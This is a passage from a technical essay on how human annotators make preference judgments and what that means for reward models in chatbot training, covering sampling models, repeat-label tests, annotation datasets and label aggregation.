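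The disturbance could also come from differences between annotators instead of randomness within each one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, model it as fixed biases that follow a Gumbel distribution across annotators. As with the personal thresholds described earlier, β then measures how similar the annotators are, not how carefully each one thinks.

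A much older derivation, by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, assumes that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options doesn't depend on the other options available. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out a year later that this assumption fails when one option duplicates another. Suppose a one-sample annotator sees the Ramaphosa answer, an exact copy of it and the Zuma answer. They choose one of the two Ramaphosa answers 70% of the time in total, as before. Luce's rule keeps the ratio of each Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma answer at 7 to 3, which raises the total to 82%. So a sampler can match the Boltzmann formula on every pair but not on three options.

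For a single set of options, the derivation by Jeon and colleagues assumes only that a person accepts a fixed average shortfall from the best reward. Using one β for every comparison is a further assumption, because the average shortfall at a constant β changes with the reward gap. At β = 1, a gap of 0.85 gives an average shortfall of about 0.25, and a gap of 3 gives 0.14. A person who accepted a shortfall of 0.25 in both cases would need a lower β, 0.79, for the second. For a gap of 0.4, even guessing gives an average shortfall of only 0.2, so to reach 0.25 this person would have to choose the worse response more often than the better one.

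#### Costly information

In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017), Matějka and McKay assume, as Xing does, that a person decides what to find out, and that each unit of information, measured by how much it reduces uncertainty, lowers their utility by λ. Here too β is 1/λ, so a high β means that gathering information lowers utility only slightly. The choice rule also includes a bias towards options that looked good at the start, equal to the logarithm of how often the person chooses that kind of option overall.

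This bias can make a reward model rank the worse response higher, even when no rare harm is involved. Suppose λ = 1 and an annotator chooses the longer response 80% of the time overall, but in one comparison the shorter response has a reward 0.85 higher. The odds of choosing the shorter response are (0.2/0.8) × e^0.85, or 0.59, so the annotator picks it 37% of the time. A reward model without a term for length would assign the longer response a reward 0.54 higher.

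On the rare-harm example, this annotator behaves very differently from a sampler because they can check whether script A deletes files, whereas the sampler only imagines what might happen. With λ = 1, checking is worthwhile, and solving the model gives a 94% chance of choosing A when it is safe and almost no chance when it isn't. If the damage depended on something the annotator couldn't check, such as how the user's folders are set up, the same theory implies that they would go by the expected values and choose B every time.

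The typo is harder to explain with this theory. With equal starting odds and λ = 1, it predicts the same 51% as ordinary Boltzmann rationality, because finding a 0.05 difference isn't worth much effort. But a typo takes almost no effort to see. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) reports a general criticism of this kind, that the usual measure of information doesn't reflect how much easier some differences are to perceive than others. One response is to let λ depend on how clearly the information is presented, as *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) does. When λ is zero, the person always finds the better option. The theory then fits the typo, but β is no longer constant across comparisons.

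A related theory describes thinking as using a limited supply of energy. As *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarizes it, β is the energy a person can use to find out which actions are good. According to *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), the best such a person can do is draw exactly one sample. That sample is an option, whereas the one-sample annotator draws a possible state of the world. The person considers a response at random and accepts it with a probability that falls as its reward drops below the best available. If there are two responses, their rewards differ by 0.85 and β = 1, the person always accepts the better response when considering it and accepts the other 43% of the time. After a rejection they start again, and they end up with the better response 70% of the time. This procedure gives the Boltzmann formula exactly, but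 only because the person can already tell what each response is worth.

#### Evidence that builds up over time

The model most similar to the sampling rule is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both choices and response times. Evidence moves randomly up and down, with an average drift towards the better option, until it reaches a threshold for A or for B. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) sets the drift equal to the reward gap, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model when one ignores response times. With a standard amount of noise, β equals the distance between the two thresholds. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) interprets this distance as caution. The distance has the same role as T, the lead a sampler waits for.

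The diffusion model assumes that the evidence for A is proportional to the reward gap and that every comparison has the same noise, which may not hold for a sampler. It therefore predicts that people will take a long time over the typo and then choose almost at random, whereas a sampler would answer quickly and correctly. *ResponseRank* uses the diffusion model to justify treating a fast response as a sign of a strong preference. With the typo, this would overestimate the reward gap, as inferring it from the choices already does.

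Response times help where the diffusion model is right. Choices alone reveal only the product of the reward gap and the threshold. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also uses the average choice divided by the average response time, which depends on the gap divided by the threshold. With both the product and the ratio, the gap and the threshold can be estimated separately. For example, if one annotator has ten times the reward gap of another and a tenth of the threshold, both choose A equally often, but the first decides 100 times as fast.

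The table gives the meaning of β in each account and what an employer could do to raise it.

| Account | What β measures | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling until one option leads | Length of deliberation | Reasons to think longer |
| Random disturbance within a person | Steadiness of judgment | Rest, fewer distractions |
| Fixed biases across people | Similarity of annotators | A more uniform pool |
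| Accepting a shortfall | Strictness about "good enough" | Higher standards |
| Costly information | Cheapness of information | Clearer layout, tools for checking |
| Drift-diffusion | Caution | Rewarding accuracy over speed |

It is often impossible to distinguish sample-based choice from Boltzmann rationality using choice rates alone. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) cites proofs that some models in which evidence builds up over time give the same choice probabilities as a model of costly information, if the information cost has the right form.

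### Is the formula only a summary of behaviour?

A developer could reply that none of this matters because the reward model has to predict what annotators choose, not how they think, just as physicists use temperature without tracking every molecule. Sun and colleagues make the related point that to pick the best of several responses, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, so any increasing function of the true reward will do.

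This is a good defence for the factual question, where the learned order is right but the gaps are the wrong size. It also covers part of the typo problem, since the email without the typo should win. But most chatbot training uses the size of the gap as well as the order. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, a gap of 4.6 multiplies the odds of the better email by 99, compared with 2.3 for naming the right president. The defence fails for the two scripts because their learned order is wrong.

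A summary of behaviour should also keep working when the stakes change. If the deleted files are easy to recover, so that the harm is 5 instead of 20, A becomes the better script by 0.4. If the files are irreplaceable and the harm is 200, A is worse by 19.1. A one-sample annotator chooses A 90% of the time in all three cases, so the labels are the same and the reward model learns the same gap of 2.2. Seven-sample annotators choose A 85% of the time when the harm is 5, but 48% of the time whether the harm is 20 or 200.

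Changing the annotators' uncertainty causes a different failure. Suppose annotators choose the better response 70% of the time in two sets of comparisons, one about facts and the other about style. The developer then gives them a reference sheet that halves their uncertainty about the facts. One-sample annotators with the logistic uncertainty described earlier will now choose the more accurate response 85% of the time. The learned gap for accuracy doubles from 0.85 to 1.7, while the gap for style stays at 0.85. The new reward model therefore gives accuracy twice as much weight relative to style, even though the annotators value it no more than before. If the sheet had halved uncertainty in every comparison, a higher β could have accounted for the change.

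Developers can let β vary between comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes methods for this and notes that estimating β requires some comparisons for which the reward is already known. Horter and colleagues vary β to give less weight to labels likely to reflect bias. A varying β can also fit the typo example, where β = 92 turns a gap of 0.05 into a 99% choice rate. Dividing by how different the options are, as in the formula for the bicycles and the pony, also varies β.

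The survey also mentions a simpler fix, which assumes that annotators follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and click at random otherwise. This leaves the prediction for the typo at 51% and makes the rare-harm example worse, because the learner attributes some of the clicks for B to random clicking and raises its estimate of the gap in favor of A from 2.2 to 2.8.

No positive β fits the rare-harm example. If B is better by 1.1 on average and annotators choose A 90% of the time, the formula requires β = −2. Jeon and colleagues call the extreme of negative β "anti-rational", meaning that the person always picks the worst option. But these annotators want the better script, and they choose the one that is probably better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that we need richer models of bounded rationality to infer people's values accurately, and this example is a clear case.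 A learner that modeled each annotator as drawing one sample could correctly interpret the 90% as the probability that A is better, but it would still need other information about how bad the harm is.

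## How to tell the kinds of annotator apart, and what annotation data show

A developer would need to know that the annotators draw samples before reading that 90% as a probability. Preference labels can't show this if each annotator judges each pair only once, however many annotators there are. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* and work out which extra questions would help.

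In their model, each annotator has a lasting type, which covers values, knowledge and how they read the instructions. For a given pair, an annotator prefers A with some probability, B with some probability, and otherwise has no preference. "No preference" includes ties, indecision and refusing to compare. If the form requires a choice, an annotator with no preference chooses A or B with equal probability.

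Score a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. Three numbers then describe the pool:

- μ is the average score across the pool.
- τ is the persistent disagreement, measured as the variance between annotators' own average scores.
- α is how often annotators have no preference.

The share of forced choices that go to A is (1 + μ)/2, so a 70/30 split means that μ is 0.4. The split doesn't determine the other two numbers, but it does limit them:

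$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

With μ at 0.4, α can range from 0 to 0.6. If everyone has a preference, τ can range from 0 to 0.84. Saravanan and colleagues show how to build a pool for every combination within these limits. One extreme is a pool of fresh samplers who each choose A 70% of the time (τ = 0, α = 0). Another is a firm pool, in which 70% of annotators always choose A and 30% always choose B (τ = 0.84, α = 0). In a third pool, 40% of annotators always prefer A, and the other 60% have no preference and flip a coin, so A again gets 70% of the choices.

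Anonymous labels from these pools have exactly the same statistics, so no test based on them can distinguish the pools. A test that correctly classifies a firm pool 90% of the time will also misclassify a pool of fresh samplers as firm 90% of the time, however many labels it uses.

An abstain button reveals α directly. In the pool with undecided annotators, 40% would choose A, 60% would abstain and nobody would choose B. The button wouldn't distinguish the fresh samplers from the firm pool, since everyone in both has a preference when choosing.

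The calculation assumes that adding a button changes nothing else. That may be optimistic, because annotators in a hurry could press it to skip hard items, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when "I don't know" becomes an option. It is also unclear how a sampler would use the button. An annotator who draws one sample sees only one possibility, so has no reason to abstain even with a posterior of 50%, whereas a full Bayesian with the same posterior might well abstain.

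### Asking the same person twice

Repeat labels reveal τ. Suppose annotator i chooses A with probability p_i, counting any coin flips. Two labels from that annotator differ with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). Averaging over the pool gives the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves:

$$D_{\text{same}} = 2E[p] - 2E[p^2]$$

Two different annotators are two independent draws from the pool, so they disagree at the rate

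$$D_{\text{diff}} = 2E[p]\,(1-E[p]) = 2E[p] - 2E[p]^2$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\left(E[p^2]-E[p]^2\right) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The last step holds because an annotator's average score is 2p − 1, whose variance is four times that of p. So disagreement between people minus disagreement within a person is half the persistent disagreement.

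In any pool that splits 70/30, two different annotators disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Firm annotators never disagree with themselves, so the difference between the two disagreement rates is 42 points and τ is 0.84. Fresh samplers also disagree with themselves 42% of the time, so τ is zero.

| Pool | Choices with an abstain button (A / none / B) | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with themselves | τ |
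|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samplers | 70% / 0% / 30% | 42% | 42% | 0 |
| Firm annotators | 70% / 0% / 30% | 42% | 0% | 0.84 |
| 40% firm for A, 60% undecided | 40% / 60% / 0% | 42% | 30% | 0.24 |

For InstructGPT's training annotators, who disagreed with one another 27.4% of the time, we know only the between-person rate.

The identity holds for each pair of responses separately, but both rates are simple averages, so we can average them over many pairs instead of collecting hundreds of labels on one. Three labels per pair are enough if two come from one annotator and the third from another. The two rates must come from the same set of pairs, because harder pairs raise both rates.

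Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels, or $250 on a budget of $5,000. But every item in that example has only one annotator, so the repeats would give the within-person rate and nothing to compare it with. Another $250 would buy a label from a second annotator on each repeated item. With 500 comparisons of each kind and rates near 42%, the difference between the rates would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. (It would describe those five annotators much better than it would describe annotators in general.)

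Repeats can mislead in at least two ways. One is memory, because the identity requires the two labels to be independent once we know who the annotator is. Fresh samplers who remember and copy half of their earlier choices would contradict themselves 21% of the time instead of 42%, the same rate as a pool in which half the annotators are firm.

The left-right order of the responses also affects how often annotators contradict themselves. If undecided annotators always click the response on the left, they will look firm when the repeat keeps the original order, but will always contradict themselves when it reverses the order. Randomizing the order separately for each showing makes their two labels independent, as the model assumes.

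### Annotators who look alike on repeats

With repeat labels, as with two items on one fact, fresh samplers look like Bayesians with random errors, and within one session a held hypothesis looks like a lasting value. Saravanan and colleagues stress that τ measures any stable difference between annotators, including different understandings of the instructions. Two annotators can each label consistently even if one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes it to mean "supportive."

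Waiting before repeating a question helps distinguish annotators with held hypotheses from those with lasting values. Part of the similarity between the casino players' guesses halved about every eight days. If annotators replaced their held hypotheses at that rate, they would contradict their first answers 21% of the time after eight days and 39% after a month. Annotators with a lasting value would never contradict themselves. A changed answer could also mean that the annotator has learned something, but learning usually moves people towards one answer. When held hypotheses are redrawn from the same posterior, as many people switch from A to B as from B to A, so the 70/30 split stays the same.

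Forgetting causes a similar pattern, since an annotator who copies old answers stops once they forget them. Linked items, such as the question about the president and the letter to him, can distinguish the two. Remembering a click helps an annotator repeat an answer only on a pair they have already seen, whereas a held hypothesis affects their answers on every pair that depends on it. The table gives the chance that a second answer agrees with the first. For values, a linked pair is one that involves the same tradeoff.

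| Annotator | Same pair, same session | Linked pair, same session | Same pair, much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with random errors | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Fresh sampler | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Fresh sampler who remembers clicks for a session | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Held-hypothesis annotator who has since redrawn | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Firm Bayesian with lasting evidence or values | 100% | 100% | 100% |

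#### Changing uncertainty and stakes separately

The top two rows are identical, so separating fresh samplers from Bayesians with random errors requires a different kind of test. An experimenter has to change either the noise or the reward gap by a known amount, because existing labels leave it ambiguous which of the two is responsible. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets the noise vary from prompt to prompt, and the ambiguity then arises separately for each prompt.

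Suppose annotators are 70% sure of Ramaphosa and earn a dollar for choosing the right answer. We can vary their confidence and the payment separately. We can also add 50 cents for choosing Zuma, whether or not that answer is right. Choosing Ramaphosa then earns 70 cents on average, and choosing Zuma earns 80 cents. The bonus doesn't change what a one-sample annotator chooses. If the sample is Ramaphosa, that answer appears to pay a dollar and Zuma 50 cents, so the annotator chooses Ramaphosa. The table compares this annotator with one who follows the Boltzmann formula on expected earnings, with β set so that both initially choose Ramaphosa 70% of the time.

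| Condition | Boltzmann chooser picks Ramaphosa | One-sample annotator picks Ramaphosa |
|---|---|---|
| 70% sure, $1 for a right answer | 70% | 70% |
| 90% sure, $1 | 84% | 90% |
| 70% sure, $3 | 93% | 70% |
| 70% sure, $1, plus 50 cents for choosing Zuma | 45% | 70% |

Detecting the gap between 84% and 90% would take a few hundred choices. The $3 prize is a weaker test than it looks, because samplers may think longer when more is at stake, and an annotator who waited for a lead of three would also choose Ramaphosa 93% of the time. The bonus is the most informative condition because it barely changes how much is at stake overall.

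Khorasani and colleagues prove a related result for a model in which one response must beat the other by a known margin. These margins can separate the reward gap from the noise, but only if we can't reproduce them by adding a fixed amount to each response's reward. Showing the same pair with and without a bonus meets this condition, because no fixed amounts could produce both a zero margin and a 50-cent margin for that pair.

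#### Three responses instead of two

Rankings help for a different reason. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that two-way comparisons can't identify the types of annotator in a mixed pool, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, half of one pool might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another pool, all six orders might be equally common. Comparisons between any two responses split 50/50 in both pools, but everyone in the first pool ranks B second, compared with a third of the second pool.

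Comparing three responses can also distinguish fresh sampling from random error. Suppose an annotator doesn't know whether the user is a beginner, an expert or in a hurry, and thinks each equally likely. A beginner would rank the responses A, B, C, an expert B, C, A, and someone in a hurry C, A, B. An annotator who imagines one kind of user for each comparison prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time.

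Boltzmann noise around a single reward can't produce these rates, because preferring A to B and B to C more often than not would mean that A has a higher reward than C. To show that an individual doesn't fit this model, the rates must come from that person's repeated judgments, because a pool of people with these three rankings as fixed preferences would show the same circle in its averages.

### Different scores for the same reply

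In PRISM, the dataset that contained the South African question, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and some of them met nearly the same prompt more than once. In their main analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such cases, and in 136 of them (20%) the annotator's two scores were at least 15 points apart. In a robustness check that applied the same cutoffs to a much wider set of 43,933 cases, the rate was 55%. The rate evidently depends heavily on which cases the analysis includes, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often annotators contradict themselves.

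In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were identical. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view.

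The Kanye West scores are roughly what we would expect from a fresh sampler. The annotator may have found the reply balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. But an annotator whose use of the scale drifted over time could have produced the same scores. The classification also depends on the researchers' reading of the content, as they acknowledge. They treated every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude, because a greeting gives little basis for a preference. And because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the cases don't show how common either kind of annotator is.

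PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, allows a cleaner comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. For each pair, between 90 and 100 annotators had rated both prompts.

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differ by over 30 points |
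|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, the averages are about a point apart, although more than a fifth of annotators changed their ratings by over 30 points. The average alone would suggest that people had stable views, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Fresh sampling or response noise would produce this pattern.

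On the reactor prompts, however, the average fell by 15 points, so the new wording must have pushed many annotators in the same direction, which independent draws from an unchanged posterior wouldn't do. One wording mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", and some annotators may have found the first more worrying or easier to understand. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so part of the shift could also reflect a real difference between them.

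#### Does inconsistency change the majority verdict?

PluriHarms has no repeat labels, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured each annotator's consistency indirectly. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and divided how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme by how much the same person's ratings varied across random sets of prompts. The resulting scores formed a continuous range instead of two groups of good and bad annotators, and demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted them. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

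This measure can penalise good judgment. A theme may contain both mild and severe prompts, and someone who distinguishes between them carefully will have more varied ratings than someone who gives every prompt a 95. That could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

The flips come from simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from the whole pool, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts would probably flip with any smaller group, so a random half of the annotators would be a useful baseline. The result shows that close majorities depend on who is in the pool, but it doesn't show that the removed ratings were noise.

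### Ten people, three days later

Of the studies covered here, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to the repeat design described above. It examines whether people like chatbot replies that draw on stored information about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

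If every participant chose their preferred reply 80% of the time on every pair, they would agree with themselves in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. It is tempting to conclude that annotators are random choosers with an 80/20 preference. But other accounts give the same figure:

- Participants might have had a fixed preference on 36% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%, which gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68%.
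- They might have held one hypothesis about every pair, with even odds between the replies, and redrawn it for 64% of the pairs during the three days.

The sample is also small, and its 75 comparisons aren't independent because they came from only ten people. Even if they were independent, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to uniform choice rates between 69/31 and 88/12. The 80/20 calculation also ignores ties, which the form allowed and which counted as a change when they followed a preference.

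We can't use the disagreement identity here because each person judged replies to their own questions, so there is no rate of disagreement between people. We also can't borrow a rate from another dataset, because its pairs may be easier or harder to judge.

In the study, when participants had first called one reply "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time (34 of 46), compared with 59% (17 of 29) for "slightly better". This 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. Even a real difference wouldn't tell us much about the kind of annotator, because a larger reward gap makes a Boltzmann chooser more consistent and a higher posterior does the same for a fresh sampler.

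HelpSteer3, a much larger preference dataset, also records how strongly annotators preferred a response. Khorasani and colleagues use these ratings, and those in its predecessor HelpSteer2, to learn a noise scale for each prompt. Most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses, which isn't enough to estimate each prompt's scale separately, so they train one model to predict the scale from features of the prompt. They caution that the predicted scale may reflect unclear instructions, difficulty or the model's own errors, and they don't treat it as a measurement of annotator noise.

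### Swapped choices and reading traces

Annotators may also be only weakly aware of what they have just chosen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On one trial in five, the explanation page displayed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none of theirs. One person had chosen a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

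This suggests that people may not copy their earlier answers as readily as one might fear, which would make repeat labels more useful. But a participant with a perfectly stable preference could miss a swap and still choose the same response again if shown both. The page showed only one response, with no reminder of the alternative, and participants may have trusted it. Some who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Wu didn't repeat the choices, so the experiment can't separate firm annotators from fresh samplers. Wu also cites experiments on faces and politics in which false feedback about a choice changed people's later preferences, which is a reason to hide earlier answers during a repeat.

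Annotators may also disagree because they have read different parts of the text. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text on the screen so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three hundred participants compared 1,000 pairs of responses, with three people judging each pair. Agreement was modest, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

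Participants skipped more words in the response they rejected than in the one they chose (about 22 against 16), and skipped most near the end. When two people disagreed, the words they read closely overlapped slightly less than when they agreed, but the difference didn't meet the study's threshold for significance. Two annotators shown the same pair may therefore have different evidence, and some of what looks like sampling could be firm judgment based on different parts of the text. The skipping may also result from the choice, if people stop reading a response once they have decided against it.

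People who disagreed with each other went back and forth between the two responses more often. They also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word versus 315. Both patterns fit annotators who keep sampling until one response is clearly ahead, since close comparisons would take longer and split people more evenly. The patterns fit the drift-diffusion model equally well, and they also fit a careful Bayesian who wants to check a detail. Each participant saw a pair only once, so de Langis and colleagues can't say whether the people who went back and forth would have changed their minds if shown it again.

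### A direct test of posterior sampling

None of the studies described here directly tests whether annotators draw posterior samples. Such a test requires knowing the posterior, which researchers don't know in ordinary annotation. They can't infer it from a 70/30 split in annotators' judgments, because they would be testing whether that split matches the posterior.

The bingo-cage experiment solved this problem by giving everyone the same prior and evidence, and something similar could work with chatbot responses. Annotators could read notes about an invented company, with enough evidence to make it 70% likely that Silva is the director and 30% likely that Okafor is. They would then judge two pairs that depend on this fact, such as an answer to a question and the opening of a letter. They would judge both pairs again later, mixed in with other items, and once more after a month. Everyone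 would then read a new note that raises the posterior to 90%.

If annotators are fresh samplers with one sample, about 42% of their repeat labels should contradict the originals. After the new note, two judgments of the same pair should differ 18% of the time. A 50-cent bonus for choosing Okafor should make no difference. Held-hypothesis annotators should answer both pairs consistently within a session, but many should have switched sides a month later. The reading traces suggest checking that everyone has read all the notes, because annotators who skipped different sentences would have different posteriors.

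The design would work only for questions of fact. When annotators judge tone or weigh honesty against kindness, experimenters can't set the right posterior in advance. Researchers could still use repeats, delays and linked items to test whether a judgment lasts, but they couldn't tell whether its variation follows the probabilities a Bayesian would assign.

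## What combining labels keeps and what it loses

Developers who collect several labels for one comparison usually combine them into a single training example and seldom use them to test their annotators. Suppose five annotators compare the two answers about South Africa's president, and four choose Ramaphosa. A majority label records a win for Ramaphosa, and a soft label records that 80% of the annotators chose him. Developers can also estimate how often each annotator errs and give the reliable ones more weight.

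*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that developers differ strikingly in how they handle disagreement among annotators, and often give partial reasons or none for their approach. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that many prominent systems take the majority vote and discard the rest as noise.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that using a majority label assumes each item has one true label, which errors obscure. They accept that assumption for tasks like counting how often a name appears in a document, but want to preserve disagreement for tasks that draw on people's own beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. Samplers don't fit this division well, because they can disagree about a plain fact and their disagreement still contains information about how strong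 the evidence is.

### How voting inflates the reward gap

If each annotator independently chooses Ramaphosa 70% of the time, a majority of three chooses him 78.4% of the time, and a majority of five 83.7%. The table gives the reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 would learn.

| Labels per comparison | Majority picks Ramaphosa | Gap from majority labels | Gap from soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
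| 1 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 1.64 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 98.3% | 4.0 | 0.85 |

The annotators' views do not change from row to row. The soft labels give the same gap in every row because the average share stays at 70% however many people vote.

In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove a general version of this. The scale of a model fitted to majority labels grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels per item. A model fitted to every label stays calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each option. In their experiments, models trained on majority labels were poorly calibrated and classified items less accurately.

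The inflation does little harm if every comparison has the same number of labels. With five each, a gap learned from a 60% split becomes 1.9 times as large and one from a 90% split 2.2 times, so the whole reward roughly doubles. A developer can cancel most of that by doubling the penalty weight λ. But if comparisons about facts get five labels and comparisons about style get one, a 70/30 split would produce a gap of 1.64 for facts and 0.85 for style. Training would then give the factual difference almost twice as much weight, only because more people had labeled it.

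Cheng and colleagues also give a reason to prefer majority labels. If the assumed choice formula is wrong, collecting more labels per item eventually stops reducing the variance of the estimated feature weights for a model fitted to every label, but it still helps a model fitted to majorities. This is because a large panel's majority depends only on which response is more popular, not on the exact shape of the choice curve. The advantage matters for samplers, whose choices often break the Boltzmann formula. If the formula is correct, using every label is more efficient: going from four labels per item to 16 cuts the variance to about a quarter, compared with about half when using majority labels. However, Cheng and colleagues assume that annotators label independently and share one underlying scoring rule, so that the more popular response is also the better one.

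A majority label also hides whether people would have accepted the losing response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge whether responses to prompts were acceptable, with three responses and three participants per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most people accepted. Participants' written reasons give some support to Chua and colleagues' view that several answers can be valid at once. The 79% figure, which they take as evidence for this view, adds very little support because random judgments would produce nearly the same result. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted every response at random at that rate, we would expect two or more majority-approved responses on 80% of prompts.

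### Three people or three samples

One person who draws three samples and goes with the majority chooses Ramaphosa 78.4% of the time, the same rate as three voters who draw one sample each. On a right-or-wrong question, the two rates match because both cases take the majority of three independent draws. A developer therefore can't tell from voted labels how much each annotator deliberated. A 78.4% rate could come from three hasty annotators per comparison or one who thinks a little longer.

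The same is true of stopping rules. If a developer keeps buying labels until one answer leads by two, the final label is equivalent to one from a single person who stops sampling at the same lead. Like that person's choices, these labels fit the Bradley-Terry model better than a fixed panel's majority votes do.

The equivalence is exact only if each voter draws one sample. Three people who each draw three samples choose Ramaphosa 88.0% of the time by majority vote, while one person with all nine samples would choose him 90.1% of the time. The loss comes from counting a person whose samples split 2–1 the same as one whose samples all agree. This loss is small on right-or-wrong questions, since a narrow win and a clear win still favour the same answer.

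### Estimating each annotator's errors

In medicine, several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently, and often nobody knows who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate anyway. Their model gives every item a true class k and every annotator i a table of probabilities C⁽ⁱ⁾, which says how often that annotator votes for each class when the truth is k. With π for how common each class is and v for the votes,

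$$P(\text{truth} = k \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_k \prod_i C^{(i)}_{k,\,v_i}$$

The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority votes. It estimates each annotator's error rates from those answers, uses the error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until both stop changing. Multiplying the probabilities requires that annotators err independently given the true answer. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) states this assumption when it uses the method.

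Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The reliable one votes for A and the other two for B. If A and B start out equally likely, the odds for A are 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the model gives A a probability of 80% even though B got more votes.

This works well when the assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated panels of three, five or seven annotators who each gave the true label with a fixed accuracy. The Dawid-Skene method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points without adversarial annotators and rose to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms.

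#### The same evidence counted five times

Fresh samplers violate Dawid-Skene's assumption that each vote adds evidence about the right answer. Suppose all five annotators choose Ramaphosa, and each has an estimated accuracy of 70%. Dawid-Skene multiplies together five odds of 7 to 3 and reaches 98.6%. That is correct if each annotator has separate evidence that leads to the right answer 70% of the time. But if they all share one calibrated posterior of 70%, the probability that Ramaphosa is president is still 70%, because five samples from that posterior contain no more evidence about the answer than one does.

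The difference also affects plain majorities. When annotators have separate evidence, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. When they sample from a shared posterior, the majority picks the likelier answer 84% of the time, but that answer is right only 70% of the time, so the majority is right 63% of the time. Adding more such annotators can't raise accuracy above 70% without more evidence, because extra labels only help the developer identify which answer the existing evidence favours.

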